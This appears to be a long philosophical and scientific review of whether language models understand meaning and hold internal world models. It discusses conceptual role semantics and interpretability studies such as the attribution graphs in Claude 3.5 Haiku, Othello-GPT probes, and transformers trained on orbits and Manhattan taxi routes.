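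Kallini and Potts explain that researchers who use models as tools need a linking hypothesis, which states how some feature of a model corresponds to something in people. For example, transformers, unlike people, have almost perfect memory for long stretches of text. If limited memory makes human languages keep related words close together, restricting a network's memory should make it worse at learning languages that separate them. Such an experiment could count against a theory even though the network is not a copy of a brain.

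Carchidi argues in *What Language Models Don't Do For Us* that a system can reproduce people's linguistic behaviour without explaining how children acquire language, and that a model's learning from data is not comparable to an infant's. This is a good objection to treating a trained model as a theory of acquisition. It is a weaker objection to using models to test claims about what any learner could extract from text, because those claims are not limited to infants. Experiments with models have already disproved some of them, so models are relevant to linguistics even if they are not theories of human language.

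### Grammar and understanding

In 1957, Chomsky used the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" to show that a sentence can be grammatical without making sense. The same distinction limits what experiments on subject-verb agreement can show about understanding. A reader who doesn't know what a "wug" or a "dax" is can still tell that "The wugs near the dax are" is correct and "The wugs near the dax is" is not. A model could likewise follow the rule perfectly without understanding what the nouns refer to.

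Futrell and Mahowald cite research in which models learned the form of a construction but not what it implies. For example, a model might recognise the grammatical pattern in "The longer the meeting, the later the train" but fail to infer that a shorter meeting would mean an earlier train. They still think it is hard to deny that current models understand language to some extent, because people can hold long and coherent conversations with them. Conversation is a different kind of evidence from correct verb agreement, because a model choosing "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" needs to know that "keys" is the plural subject, but not that keys open locks.

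## Is understanding a grasp of how ideas connect, and do models have it?

Anyone who understands what keys are for knows that locks secure doors and that someone who has lost her key may not get in. Many people would say that understanding is knowing such connections. Philosophers use such connections to answer two questions that debates about language models often confuse. One is what gives the word "key" its meaning, and the other is what it takes to understand a subject, such as how locks work.

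### Meaning something and understanding it

Conceptual role semantics is a theory of meaning on which a concept gets its content from its place in a web of inferences. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars thought that the inference from "This is an apple" to "This is a fruit" was good as it stood, without the unstated premise that logicians traditionally add, that all apples are fruit. He also thought that accepting inferences like this one was part of having the concept of an apple. Ned Block described conceptual roles in psychological terms, as the ways perceptions, thoughts and actions affect one another. Robert Brandom describes them in social terms, as moves in a practice of giving and asking for reasons.

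Jonathan Kvanvig, Catherine Elgin and Stephen Grimm instead try to say what understanding adds to knowledge. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, repeats a standard example in which a child is told that faulty wiring caused a house fire. She knows why the house burned down, but cannot explain how faulty wiring starts a fire. Kvanvig would say that she has not grasped how the relevant facts explain and support one another. Grimm emphasises the ability to anticipate how changing one part of a system would affect the rest. Elgin focuses on whole bodies of ideas, and allows them to include useful simplifications that are not strictly true.

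The child means the same by "wire" and "fire" as an electrician does, but understands less about them. So we could have a complete theory of what a model's words mean and still not know how much the model understands. Kvanvig's view of what the child lacks is also compatible with different theories of meaning, including the theory that words get their meaning from causal chains.

### Justice, postage stamps and force

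Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use conceptual roles to answer Bender and Koller. They point out that "justice" and "wit" are meaningful although they name no object you could point at. Even a word for an ordinary object may not get its meaning from the objects it applies to. A country could make postage stamps out of glass or issue them only online, and intelligent ants might use scents as stamps. Nobody considers all these possibilities when learning the word. People learn, roughly, that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. When credit cards appeared, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them, because a change in the concept of payment carried over to the concept of a stamp.

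Piantadosi and Hill also use Block's example of the equation f = m·a (force equals mass times acceleration), which relates the three terms without quite defining any of them. Most people who use the equation cannot say what mass ultimately is, but their thoughts about mass still have meaning.

The argument for language models then has four steps:

1. The meaning of a concept comes mainly from its relations to other concepts.
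2. These relations shape what people write.
3. So text contains evidence of the relations, and a learner could work back to them.
4. Models succeed at tasks that require the right relations, which suggests that they have learned at least some of them.

Piantadosi and Hill compare step 3 to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produced those movements. People write about justice, for example, that a punishment should fit the offence, that a judge who takes bribes acts unjustly and that a fair procedure can still convict an innocent person. A learner who worked out how these claims fit together would have much of what people have when they understand the word "justice".

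The examples show that a word can be meaningful without referring to anything we can perceive. They do not show that reference is unimportant for words such as "coconut", and Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that it is. They treat reference as one part of a concept's role that matters for some concepts and not others. Test scores are not enough to support step 4. Piantadosi and Hill themselves hold that we can find out what a model's words mean only by examining how its internal states relate to each other.

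### Is a conceptual role enough for meaning?

In Block's theory, conceptual roles connect what a person perceives with what she does. Millière and Buckner object that language models have neither sensory inputs nor behaviour in any straightforward sense. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that people's conceptual roles depend on bodily experience and social norms, so a model that reproduces the relations between words may not have concepts like ours.

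Piantadosi and Hill reply that a concept with missing connections is poorer but not empty. Before chemists discovered that water is H₂O, the word "water" had no connection to hydrogen or oxygen, but it still meant something. This reply works well for "justice" or "prime number", because these concepts' roles consist largely of links to other concepts. It is less convincing for "red", since recognising red things is a large part of what most people can do with that concept. The objection is also weaker against models that process images or act as agents. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, note that Brandom's version of the theory allows perception to contribute to a concept's role. They think models that process images could fit this version, while text-only models fit a stricter one that leaves perception out.

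Another difficulty is that if every connection contributes to meaning, then every new belief changes the meaning of every word. A person who learned that tomatoes are botanically fruits would no longer mean the same thing by "fruit", or by "apple", and no two people would ever mean exactly the same thing. The usual reply is that communication requires only similar meanings, and the history of "water" shows how a concept can grow without being replaced. But philosophers have no agreed way to measure how similar two meanings are. The problem is a reason to doubt the theory, but since it arises for people as much as for models, it doesn't show that models in particular lack meaning.

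In a related example from Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, people infer "dangerous" from "brown cow". The theory then seems to make danger part of the phrase's meaning, although neither "brown" nor "cow" contributes it, and the danger is surely a fact about some cows. Arai and Tsugawa answer that there is no sharp line between truths about meaning and truths about the world, and that a model learns "Bachelors are unmarried" and "Brown cows are dangerous" from text in the same way. But children also hear both kinds of sentence in the same way, and they can later easily imagine a gentle brown cow while rejecting a married bachelor. Researchers could test whether a model makes the same distinction.

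Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a word's role in inference does not determine when a sentence is true. Suppose a model follows the textbook rules for "and", inferring "A and B" from A together with B, and inferring each of them from "A and B". An electronic AND gate follows the same pattern, because its output is high exactly when both inputs are high. But the voltages need not stand for anything true or false, and if an engineer lets low voltage stand for "true", the same gate computes "or". Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a model's "and" has its usual meaning only if the words on either side already express something that can be true or false, and they deny that the model's words do.

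The best reply is that a language has vastly more connections than a gate, and each connection rules out some interpretations. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, points to programs that match words across languages without a dictionary or any translated text. In the internal states of a model trained on English, "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "Tuesday", and the equivalent German words show a similar pattern. With enough such relations, a program can match the two vocabularies. Similarly, a model's web of concepts might fit our perceptions of the world much better in one way than in any other.

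This shows that relations between words can carry enough information to identify a word's counterpart in another language. But the program matches one set of representations with another, so the result does not show that the relations alone make the word refer to dogs. Søgaard recognises this and claims evidence only for a weak kind of reference, to some representation of the world rather than to the world itself.

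Arai and Tsugawa instead define truth as what participants in a practice accept as correct, rather than as agreement with the world. They point out that if we changed "Apples are red" to "Apples are rainbow-colored" throughout the training text, a model would come to believe the new sentence. But we would naturally say that this model was wrong about apples, and it could be wrong only if its sentence had conditions under which it would be true.

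In Brandom's theory, a person is answerable for her inferences as well as her assertions, so Fenoglio's objection that models undertake no commitments applies to their inferences too. Arai and Tsugawa reply that human feedback during training acts as a sanction on incorrect answers.

That reply shows that models are subject to norms, but not that they hold themselves or anyone else to them. A dog can learn from praise and scolding to stay off a sofa without being able to ask whether the rule is justified. Arai and Tsugawa also acknowledge that Brandom reserves concepts for rational beings and builds his theory on whole propositions, whereas a model calculates with continuous vectors. The objection is therefore strong against treating models as speakers in Brandom's sense, but much weaker against Piantadosi and Hill, who need only Block's idea that a role consists in how internal states affect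 one another.

Models may still not have such roles. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* expresses doubt that their processing resembles the kind of inference the theory describes. To find out, researchers have to trace how a model gets from a question to an answer.

### A diagnosis inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They gave it a short medical case about a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was high, at 162/98, and her liver enzymes were mildly elevated. The model had to complete a sentence naming the one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Its most likely answer was "visual disturbances", and its second most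 likely was protein in the urine.

These are good answers, because both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy involving high blood pressure. But a model could have produced them in two ways. It might have gone straight from words such as "gestation" and "headache" to "visual disturbances", because they often occur together in medical texts. Or it might have first worked out the likely disease, and then its other symptoms.

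To find out which, Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to imitate part of the model's calculation, using 30 million features that are easier to interpret than the model's own units. They then drew up an attribution graph, which is a map of how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. The graph showed the following route:

1. Features for the pregnancy, the blood pressure and the other findings became active.
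2. These activated features for preeclampsia, a word that did not appear in the prompt. Pregnancy contributed most, then blood pressure. Features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, a rival explanation, also became active.
3. The preeclampsia features activated features for other signs of the disease, including problems with vision and protein in the urine.
4. Those features raised the probability of the two answers.

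The graph describes the imitation, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the route in the original model. When they inhibited the preeclampsia features, the features for its other symptoms switched off, and the model's most likely answer became "decreased appetite", a common symptom of gallbladder disorders. This is better evidence than a loss of accuracy would have been, because if the intervention had only damaged the model, there would be no particular reason to expect a symptom that fitted the other diagnosis.

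The experiment supports step 4 of Piantadosi and Hill's argument in this case. The model has an internal state that links pregnancy and high blood pressure to disturbed vision, and it uses that state even when nobody mentions preeclampsia. The state therefore has at least part of the conceptual role of preeclampsia.

The result is less decisive about understanding in Kvanvig's or Grimm's sense. A student who had memorised a table of diseases and symptoms could take the same steps from symptoms to disease to further symptoms without knowing why preeclampsia affects eyesight. She would grasp more connections than someone who had memorised only which symptoms go together, but not the connections that explain the disease.

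Lindsey and colleagues traced three more cases. For a woman with a sudden severe headache, the model suggested asking about neck stiffness, partly through features for bleeding around the brain. For a patient with fever, confusion and a stiff neck, it reached "rash" through features for meningitis. In the third, less clear case, the model suggested asking a tired, breathless man about chest pain, partly through features for a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, but his listed symptoms contributed only weakly to those features. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model was comparing diagnoses. They think it often uses several rules of thumb at once, some medically sounder than others.

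### From Dallas to Austin by two routes

The question about the capital of the state containing Dallas shows this mixture more simply. The features for Texas combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the features for naming a capital, it produced words that were not capitals. Then they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

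The last result is hard to explain if the model had only memorised that "Dallas" goes with "Austin", because the prompt still contained "Dallas". Yet the graph also showed a direct connection from the Dallas features to "Austin", bypassing Texas. The model was using a two-step inference and a shortcut at the same time, and both favoured the correct answer, so someone who saw only the answer could not tell how much each contributed.

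In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) compare such a model to a jury whose members reason with varying skill but must return one verdict. They argue that people's abilities usually go together, so when a doctor gives a good explanation, we can reasonably infer that the doctor will also make sensible predictions. This inference is riskier for a model, because different mechanisms may produce the explanation and the prediction. Concluding from one failure that a model has no sound procedure is also risky, because a worse procedure may have determined the output instead.

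The California experiment is only one case, but it is enough to disprove the claim that language models only ever go directly from the words in a prompt to words that often accompany them. It cannot show how often a model takes the better, less direct route. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published examples from those successes. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. Queloz and Beckmann therefore think the diagnosis experiment can justify trust only in the same type of diagnosis for the same type of case.

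Later studies have strengthened the evidence for the capital-city result. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits for such questions in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. They used the model's own units, so their result does not depend on a second network that imitates it. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports a larger test with 100 questions, half requiring a US state as the middle step and half a country. An automatic method found features for the middle step in 97 cases, and people who checked the other three found them in two. Doubling the activity of these features made the correct answer more likely, and switching them off made it less likely.

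There is less evidence about larger models. *ADAG* (2026), which automates the description of such graphs, mainly uses Llama 3.1 8B but also analyzes Qwen3 32B, a newer model with four times as many weights. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for research on the insides of models, several groups have rebuilt the tracing method for open models, but the models it lists have at most a few billion weights. The strongest current models do far better on difficult questions, but we can't infer from that alone which routes they take.

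A question about a capital also needs only two facts, while understanding a disease involves many. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that a doctor should want to know whether a model's diagnosis fits its answers about the disease's course, complications and treatment. Researchers could inhibit the preeclampsia features while asking about each of these. If all the answers changed in medically sensible ways, that would be evidence that the model draws on one connected body of information about the disease. If only the answer about symptoms changed, the model might have learned separate associations for each kind of question, or the other answers might come from other features for the same disease. This would test more than asking for a definition of preeclampsia, since a model can define a concept correctly and still fail to apply it.

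## Do language models represent the world inside?

The preeclampsia features in Claude 3.5 Haiku become active when a prompt describes a patient with signs of the disease, and they lead the model to produce questions about other signs. Many engineers would say these features represent preeclampsia, but engineers often use "represent" for any internal activity that correlates with something in the input. Philosophers and cognitive scientists usually require more than correlation before they say a system represents something.

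### Information, use and error

Millière and Buckner set out what most theories of representation require. An internal state represents something only if:

1. it carries information about that thing,
2. the system uses this information to guide what it does, and
3. the state can be wrong.

The possibility of error is the hardest to account for. Suppose a cell in a frog's brain fires when a fly passes, and the frog shoots out its tongue. Sometimes a bee also makes the cell fire. If the cell stands for whatever makes it fire, then it stands for "fly or bee", and a frog that catches a bee has made no mistake. Most theories avoid this result by appealing to function. The cell is there because catching flies helped frogs survive, so its function is to detect flies, and it misrepresents a bee as a fly. For a language model, training takes the place of evolution, as in Mollo and Millière's account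 of grounding.

Researchers can use a probe to test whether a model's internal state carries information about something, and an intervention to test whether the model uses that information, as they did with grammatical number. To test whether the state can be wrong, they look at the model's mistakes, such as continuing "The key to the cabinets" with "are". If a probe classifies the subject as plural when the model makes this mistake, and shifting the activity towards "singular" makes the model write "is", then the mistake probably came from a wrong internal state. Experiments alone can't settle what the state is supposed to carry information about, so researchers also need a theory of function.

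### What counts as a world model?

Millière and Buckner define a world model, in a minimal sense, as an internal representation that preserves the structure of some domain and that the system depends on to succeed. A subway map, for example, preserves the order of the stations and where lines cross, but usually not the distances. The second condition is needed because someone could match the books on a shelf to the stations on a line, but the books would serve as a map only if somebody used them to find their way.

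Some researchers also require global coherence, meaning that all the parts of the model must fit together. A tourist may think that the library is north of the station, the bank is north of the library, and the station is north of the bank. Each belief could guide a walk, but no map could show all three as true. Others require a system to use its model for simulation and planning, as a driver does when she works out at home how to avoid a closed bridge. A system can meet the minimal definition without meeting either requirement, so people who accept the same experimental results may disagree about whether it has a world model.

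### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. A list of moves doesn't directly show each disc's current color, because a disc may change color many times after a player places it.

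In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of random legal moves in the board game Othello. They didn't give it the rules or a board. Each playable square was one of 60 tokens, and nothing in the input indicated which squares were neighbors. After training, the network's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check whether it had memorized games, they trained another copy on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves. That copy still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

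They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, while similar probes on an untrained network misclassified about a quarter. So the trained network carried information about the board.

To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues altered its activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite color. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves it predicted and legal ones it missed. The average fell from 2.68 errors per position without the alteration to 0.12 with it. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have found the legal moves on those boards by recalling memorized games.

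Li and colleagues needed probes that were themselves small neural networks, and probes that powerful might work out the board rather than find it in Othello-GPT's activity. Simple linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activity, were wrong about more than 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that these probes had been trained to read each disc's colour, whereas Othello-GPT represents whether the disc belongs to the player about to move. Linear probes trained to read "mine", "yours" or "empty" were 99.6% accurate. Adding a single vector to the activity in each layer could also change a disc's owner in the network's representation, after which the network made 0.10 errors per position.

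Later in a game, the network apparently predicts moves using both its internal board and some shortcut. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. Most of the remaining empty squares may be legal by then, so a method that takes less computation could work. But changing the internal board late in the game still changed the predicted moves.

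Later work found that Othello-GPT also works out the board in an untidy way. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit, which Lin and colleagues had found in 2024, that follows a rule about just a few squares. A programmer would instead write one rule for captures and apply it everywhere. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the unit pushes the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is often right, because a move at A4 may well capture the discs beside it, but not always.

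Singh and colleagues found that short rules about the board described 913 of the 2,048 units in one layer well. They then switched off the units that respond when a particular line of discs makes a move legal. With the middle of the board excluded, the move's probability fell to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that line made the move legal, compared with 0.76% of the positions where a different line did. The units therefore do what their rules suggest, but in most positions other parts of the network keep the move fairly likely.

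Millière and Buckner report an interpretation that Othello-GPT uses a "bag of heuristics" instead of one consistent method, and they treat this as evidence against global coherence. This is stronger evidence against a coherent method than against a coherent result, because a network can build an accurate board from hundreds of local rules, just as a surveyor can draw an accurate map from hundreds of separate measurements. Othello-GPT therefore has a world model in the minimal sense. But there is no evidence that it plays out future moves on its internal board, so it has not met the demand for simulation and planning.

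### Places and dates in Llama-2

Othello-GPT learned one small, artificial world. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for representations of the real world in Llama-2, a family of general-purpose models trained on ordinary text. They gave the models the names of places and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the models' activity. They did the same for dates, using historical figures, works of art and news headlines. The probes worked for names they had not been trained on, and the same spatial representation covered different kinds of place, such as cities and landmarks. Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual units whose activity varied with a place's position or an event's date.

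A model can learn such a map from text alone, because writers tend to mention nearby places together. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2012 study by Louwerse and Benesh, which found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of its fictional world, Middle-earth.

For the same reason, a successful probe is weaker evidence here than the interventions on Othello-GPT. Llama-2 might have similar internal states for Lyon and Marseille because similar articles mention them, and never use their coordinates to answer a question. A researcher could test whether it uses them by shifting the state for Lyon towards the coordinates of Madrid. If the model then gave distances and neighboring towns that fitted the new position, but still described Lyon as a French city known for its food, it would be using a map rather than just general associations with the city.

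### Orbits without Newton

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he had discovered that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to many other problems. According to Newton, the force between a planet and the sun is

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that learned to predict orbits would discover this law too.

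Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, scoring above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect. To test what it had learned, they examined how it generalized from a few examples, because a physicist who knows Newton's law needs very little data to work out the forces in an unfamiliar system. They trained the network further to estimate the force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it 1% of the true values, and its estimates of the rest were poor.

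They then trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its answers. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison program that received the true positions, velocities and masses recovered Newton's law every time.

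The network failed to recover Newton's law of gravitation even though Vafa and colleagues gave it enough information to do so. A planet's path around a much heavier sun is almost no guide to the planet's own mass, so the force can't be calculated from the path alone. But they also gave the network two correct force values from each system on which they tested it. Since the masses don't change, those values were enough to work out the masses' contribution, which left only the effect of distance. The network also failed to recover the law when they tried pairs of bodies with similar masses.

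*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traces the failure to assumptions that the network lacked. For example, Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, and before training the network had no reason to treat neighboring tokens as neighboring positions. The length of the path that the network could see also mattered. Over a short time step t, a planet's next position is approximately

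next ≈ current + (current − previous) + acceleration × t²

This formula requires only the last two positions and the acceleration, which depends on the force, whereas fitting an ellipse requires a longer stretch of the path. With the missing assumptions added, transformers limited to a short stretch learned a Newtonian model based on forces, while those given a long stretch learned a Keplerian model based on geometry.

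Transformers can learn Newton's law from orbits, but they can also predict orbits accurately without learning it. A network that had learned Kepler's ellipses would have a world model of orbits in the minimal sense, because ellipses preserve the structure of a planet's path, but it would not have a world model of gravity. A claim that a system has a world model should therefore specify what the model represents.

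Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello. They labeled each board 0 or 1 at random, trained networks on 100 labeled examples, and checked whether the networks gave the same answer for different lists of moves that led to the same board. A transformer trained to predict Othello moves did no better than an untrained one (0.70 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect). It was also worse than the untrained one at giving different answers for different boards. A network can evidently use a representation of the board to predict the next move without using it to learn a new task.

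### The taxi model and its impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied the same question in a less abstract setting in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, where they trained transformers on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each route gave a starting point, a destination, and then directions such as north or southwest. The transformers never saw the map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One learned from the shortest routes between real pickup and drop-off points, another from routes that varied as if traffic had changed, and a third from random walks.

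All three models chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time. To explain why this is weak evidence of a map, Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because the columns are rarely full.

Their own tests examine longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, any legal continuation of one is also legal for the other. The compression test checks whether a network accepts the same continuations for both. Even the random-walk network did so for only half the places tested. It was almost perfect on the opposite test, which checks whether a network recognizes when different places allow different continuations.

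Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. They started with the real intersections and added false streets only when a route could not fit the true map. The map still had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. They then took correct routes and inserted random mistakes as often as the network made them. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the network was not just making occasional mistakes with a good map. According to Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, Vafa thought that the network was in effect rebuilding its map at every turn and had no real conception of Manhattan.

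Detours also caused failures. When the researchers replaced one turn in ten with a random legal turn, the network trained on shortest routes completed only 8% of its journeys legally. The network trained on random walks completed all of its journeys under the same conditions, but only 51% when the researchers replaced three turns in four with the legal turn it had assigned the lowest probability.

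### A faithful map inside the same network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's internal activity and came to a different conclusion. To get a feature for each intersection, they averaged the network's activity over many moments when the taxi was there, then subtracted the average over all intersections. On new rides, they used these features to work out where the taxi was, and for 99.6% of intersections they were right at least 90% of the time.

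The researchers tested whether the network uses its features for intersections by "teleporting" the taxi. For example, when the taxi was one block south of its destination and should go north, they removed the feature for that intersection and added the one for an intersection a block east of the destination, from which the taxi should go west. In 200 such tests, the network chose the turn that was right for the new position 93% of the time. It never chose that turn without the change, and chose it only 8% of the time when the researchers added the feature for a random intersection.

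The researchers tested whether the network also represented the streets by activating an intersection's feature, giving the network a direction and checking which other feature's activation grew most. That feature represented the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3%. The network also had a "goal compass", a pattern of activity that indicated the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed it, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

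These results meet the conditions for information and use. But although a probe could also read each intersection's latitude and longitude very accurately, Beckmann and colleagues didn't show that the network uses those coordinates. And for almost a quarter of streets, another intersection's feature grew more than the correct intersection's. That may be a fault in the map or in the method of reading it.

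The network has a good map but still produces impossible streets. Beckmann and colleagues trace most of the illegal moves to the network losing track of where the taxi was. The network stores thousands of intersections in a small part of its internal state, so their features overlap. If the feature for the current intersection weakens, the feature for another can become stronger. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at the other intersection but impossible at the current one.

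Vafa's tests made this more likely because they used pairs of places that were typically 32 moves apart, while the taxi's training rides typically began 9 moves from the destination. On long rides, the signal for the current position became much weaker when the taxi was still far from its destination.

In the clearest cases, which made up a quarter of the illegal moves, strengthening the correct position reduced the probability of an illegal move by 56%, and removing the wrong intersection's activity reduced it by 55%. This meets the test for error, because the network had a state for the wrong place, acted on it, and did better when researchers corrected it. By this test, the taxi network provides even better evidence of representation than Othello-GPT, because what its internal states represent can explain its mistakes.

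Many slips do no harm, because the network gives similar features to intersections that allow the same turns. Vafa and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their later study, when they trained Othello networks to write out the board. The networks often got the board wrong, but the legal moves on it were still right. Vafa and colleagues took this as a sign that the networks recover only as much of the board as they need for the next move. In the taxi network, however, Beckmann and colleagues found accurate features for individual intersections as well as the grouping by allowed turns.

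They also challenge the compression test. In 146 pairs of routes to the same place, the network's activity always indicated the correct final intersection for both routes, even in the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures arose later, as the network assessed long continuations. When the researchers moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, even though the network had almost always located the taxi correctly at the start.

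As a final check, they added the feature for the correct intersection after every move:

| Test of the random-walk network | Before | With position reinforced |
|---|---|---|
| Long rides with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Success with repeated detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score (1 is perfect) | 0.52 | 0.69 |

This removed most of the illegal rides but did much less to fix the problems with detours and compression. So losing track of position is an important part of the explanation, but it may not be the whole explanation. The reinforcement also required the researchers to know where the taxi was, so it doesn't show that the network could have corrected itself.

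Vafa's measurements are still valid. By the 2024 study's definition, a network recovers the map only if it allows exactly the routes that the streets allow, and the random-walk network doesn't. But we can no longer infer a bad internal map from its bad routes, because a tourist with an accurate map can also get lost by misjudging where she is on it. In the other two networks, poor behavior does go with a poor map. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% of intersections equally reliably in the network trained on shortest routes, and 17% in the one trained on varied routes.

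### From one domain to general-purpose models

These small networks show that learning to predict sequences can produce an internal model that guides behavior. They were also unusually easy to study. Researchers can list every square of an Othello board or every intersection in Manhattan and calculate the correct state after each move, but they have no such list for marriage, inflation or the weather.

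The training data were also unusual, because random taxi routes and random Othello games reach odd situations that purposeful drivers and players avoid. Vafa and colleagues found in 2024 that a network trained on Othello tournament games did badly on their tests and failed immediately when they forced it to make unexpected moves, while one trained on random games was nearly perfect. Most text is also written with a purpose, which is a reason to expect networks trained on it to have patchier models of the world, though the variety of text may make up for some of the gaps.

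The type of network seems to matter less. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways. But they trained the models on the game, so their result doesn't show what such models learn about other domains from ordinary text.

Vafa and colleagues also tested general-purpose models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. "Ana is in seat 1 and Ben is in seat 2" describes the same arrangement as "Ana is in seat 1 and Cleo is in seat 3", so both should allow the same further statements. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that gave enough information for a single answer, but scored only 0.21 on compression. The best score among eight models was 0.53. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and today's models reason much better. The taxi case also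 shows that a low compression score can come from trouble with the continuation rather than confusion about the current state. Only looking inside the models could settle which caused the low scores here.

Beckmann and colleagues cite recent studies that found internal representations of space in language tasks, including work from 2025 and 2026 by Tehenan and colleagues and by Xia and colleagues. They also cite a 2026 study by Lepori and colleagues, which found that language models can form a representation from information in the prompt and then sometimes fail to use it. This resembles the taxi network, which made errors even though its map remained intact.

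Claude 3.5 Haiku's two-step reasoning from Dallas to Texas to Austin is still some of the clearest evidence from a general-purpose model, because changing the middle step changed the answer as predicted. It shows that the model represents and uses a relation between a city and its state. A map of the United States would need many such relations that fit together. Researchers could look for such a map by changing where the model represents a city as being and checking whether its answers about the city's state, neighbors, distance from other cities and local time all change to match.

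Even a complete internal map would not show that a model can make new ones. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) describes two hypothetical systems with the same map of six places and the same method of finding routes. Both then receive reports about which of the 15 possible connections exist in a new network of six places. One draws a new map, while the other keeps using the old one. Questions about the first map could not have revealed this difference, because both systems answer them identically. Similarly, Othello-GPT's internal board is not evidence that the model could learn another game from a description of the rules. General-purpose models often receive descriptions of new situations in their prompts, so researchers can test them for this ability directly. They can describe an unfamiliar network of places, find the model's internal state for one of the places, and check whether changing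 that state leads to the right new route.

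## Would an internal model of the world amount to understanding?

If researchers found a map as good as the taxi network's inside a large language model, but covering far more than one city, some people would conclude that the model understands the world. The computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote in 2023 that language models build world models complex enough for them to understand the world to some extent, and cited Othello-GPT as evidence. Melanie Mitchell, Krakauer's co-author, wrote in 2025 that mental world models seem key to human understanding. Gupta and Pruthi (2026) quote both in *Beyond World Models*. Ng's inference requires world models to be sufficient for understanding. Mitchell's remark suggests that they are necessary, at least for people, and either claim could be true without the other.

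### Dominoes and electrons

Gupta and Pruthi argue that a world model is not sufficient for understanding. They use "world model" to mean an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They don't deny that AI systems can understand things.

One of their cases is a computer made of dominoes, which Douglas Hofstadter imagined in 2007. Each domino springs back up shortly after it falls, so signals can travel along the rows repeatedly, split, join and loop. To find out whether 641 is prime, you place 641 dominoes in an input row and tip the first one. The machine then tests possible divisors. If it finds one, dominoes fall along a "divisor stretch", and if it finds none, along a "prime stretch". For 641, the dominoes in the divisor stretch never fall.

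A system that tracked every domino could trace why a given domino stayed up, from its neighbor back through the whole machine. But this account would leave out the fact that 641 is prime, which explains the entire pattern. The system could predict what would happen with 642 dominoes by simulating the machine again, but it would have to do this for every number and every new machine, while someone who understands prime numbers knows that any correctly built machine, whether made of dominoes or transistors, will give the same answer for 641.

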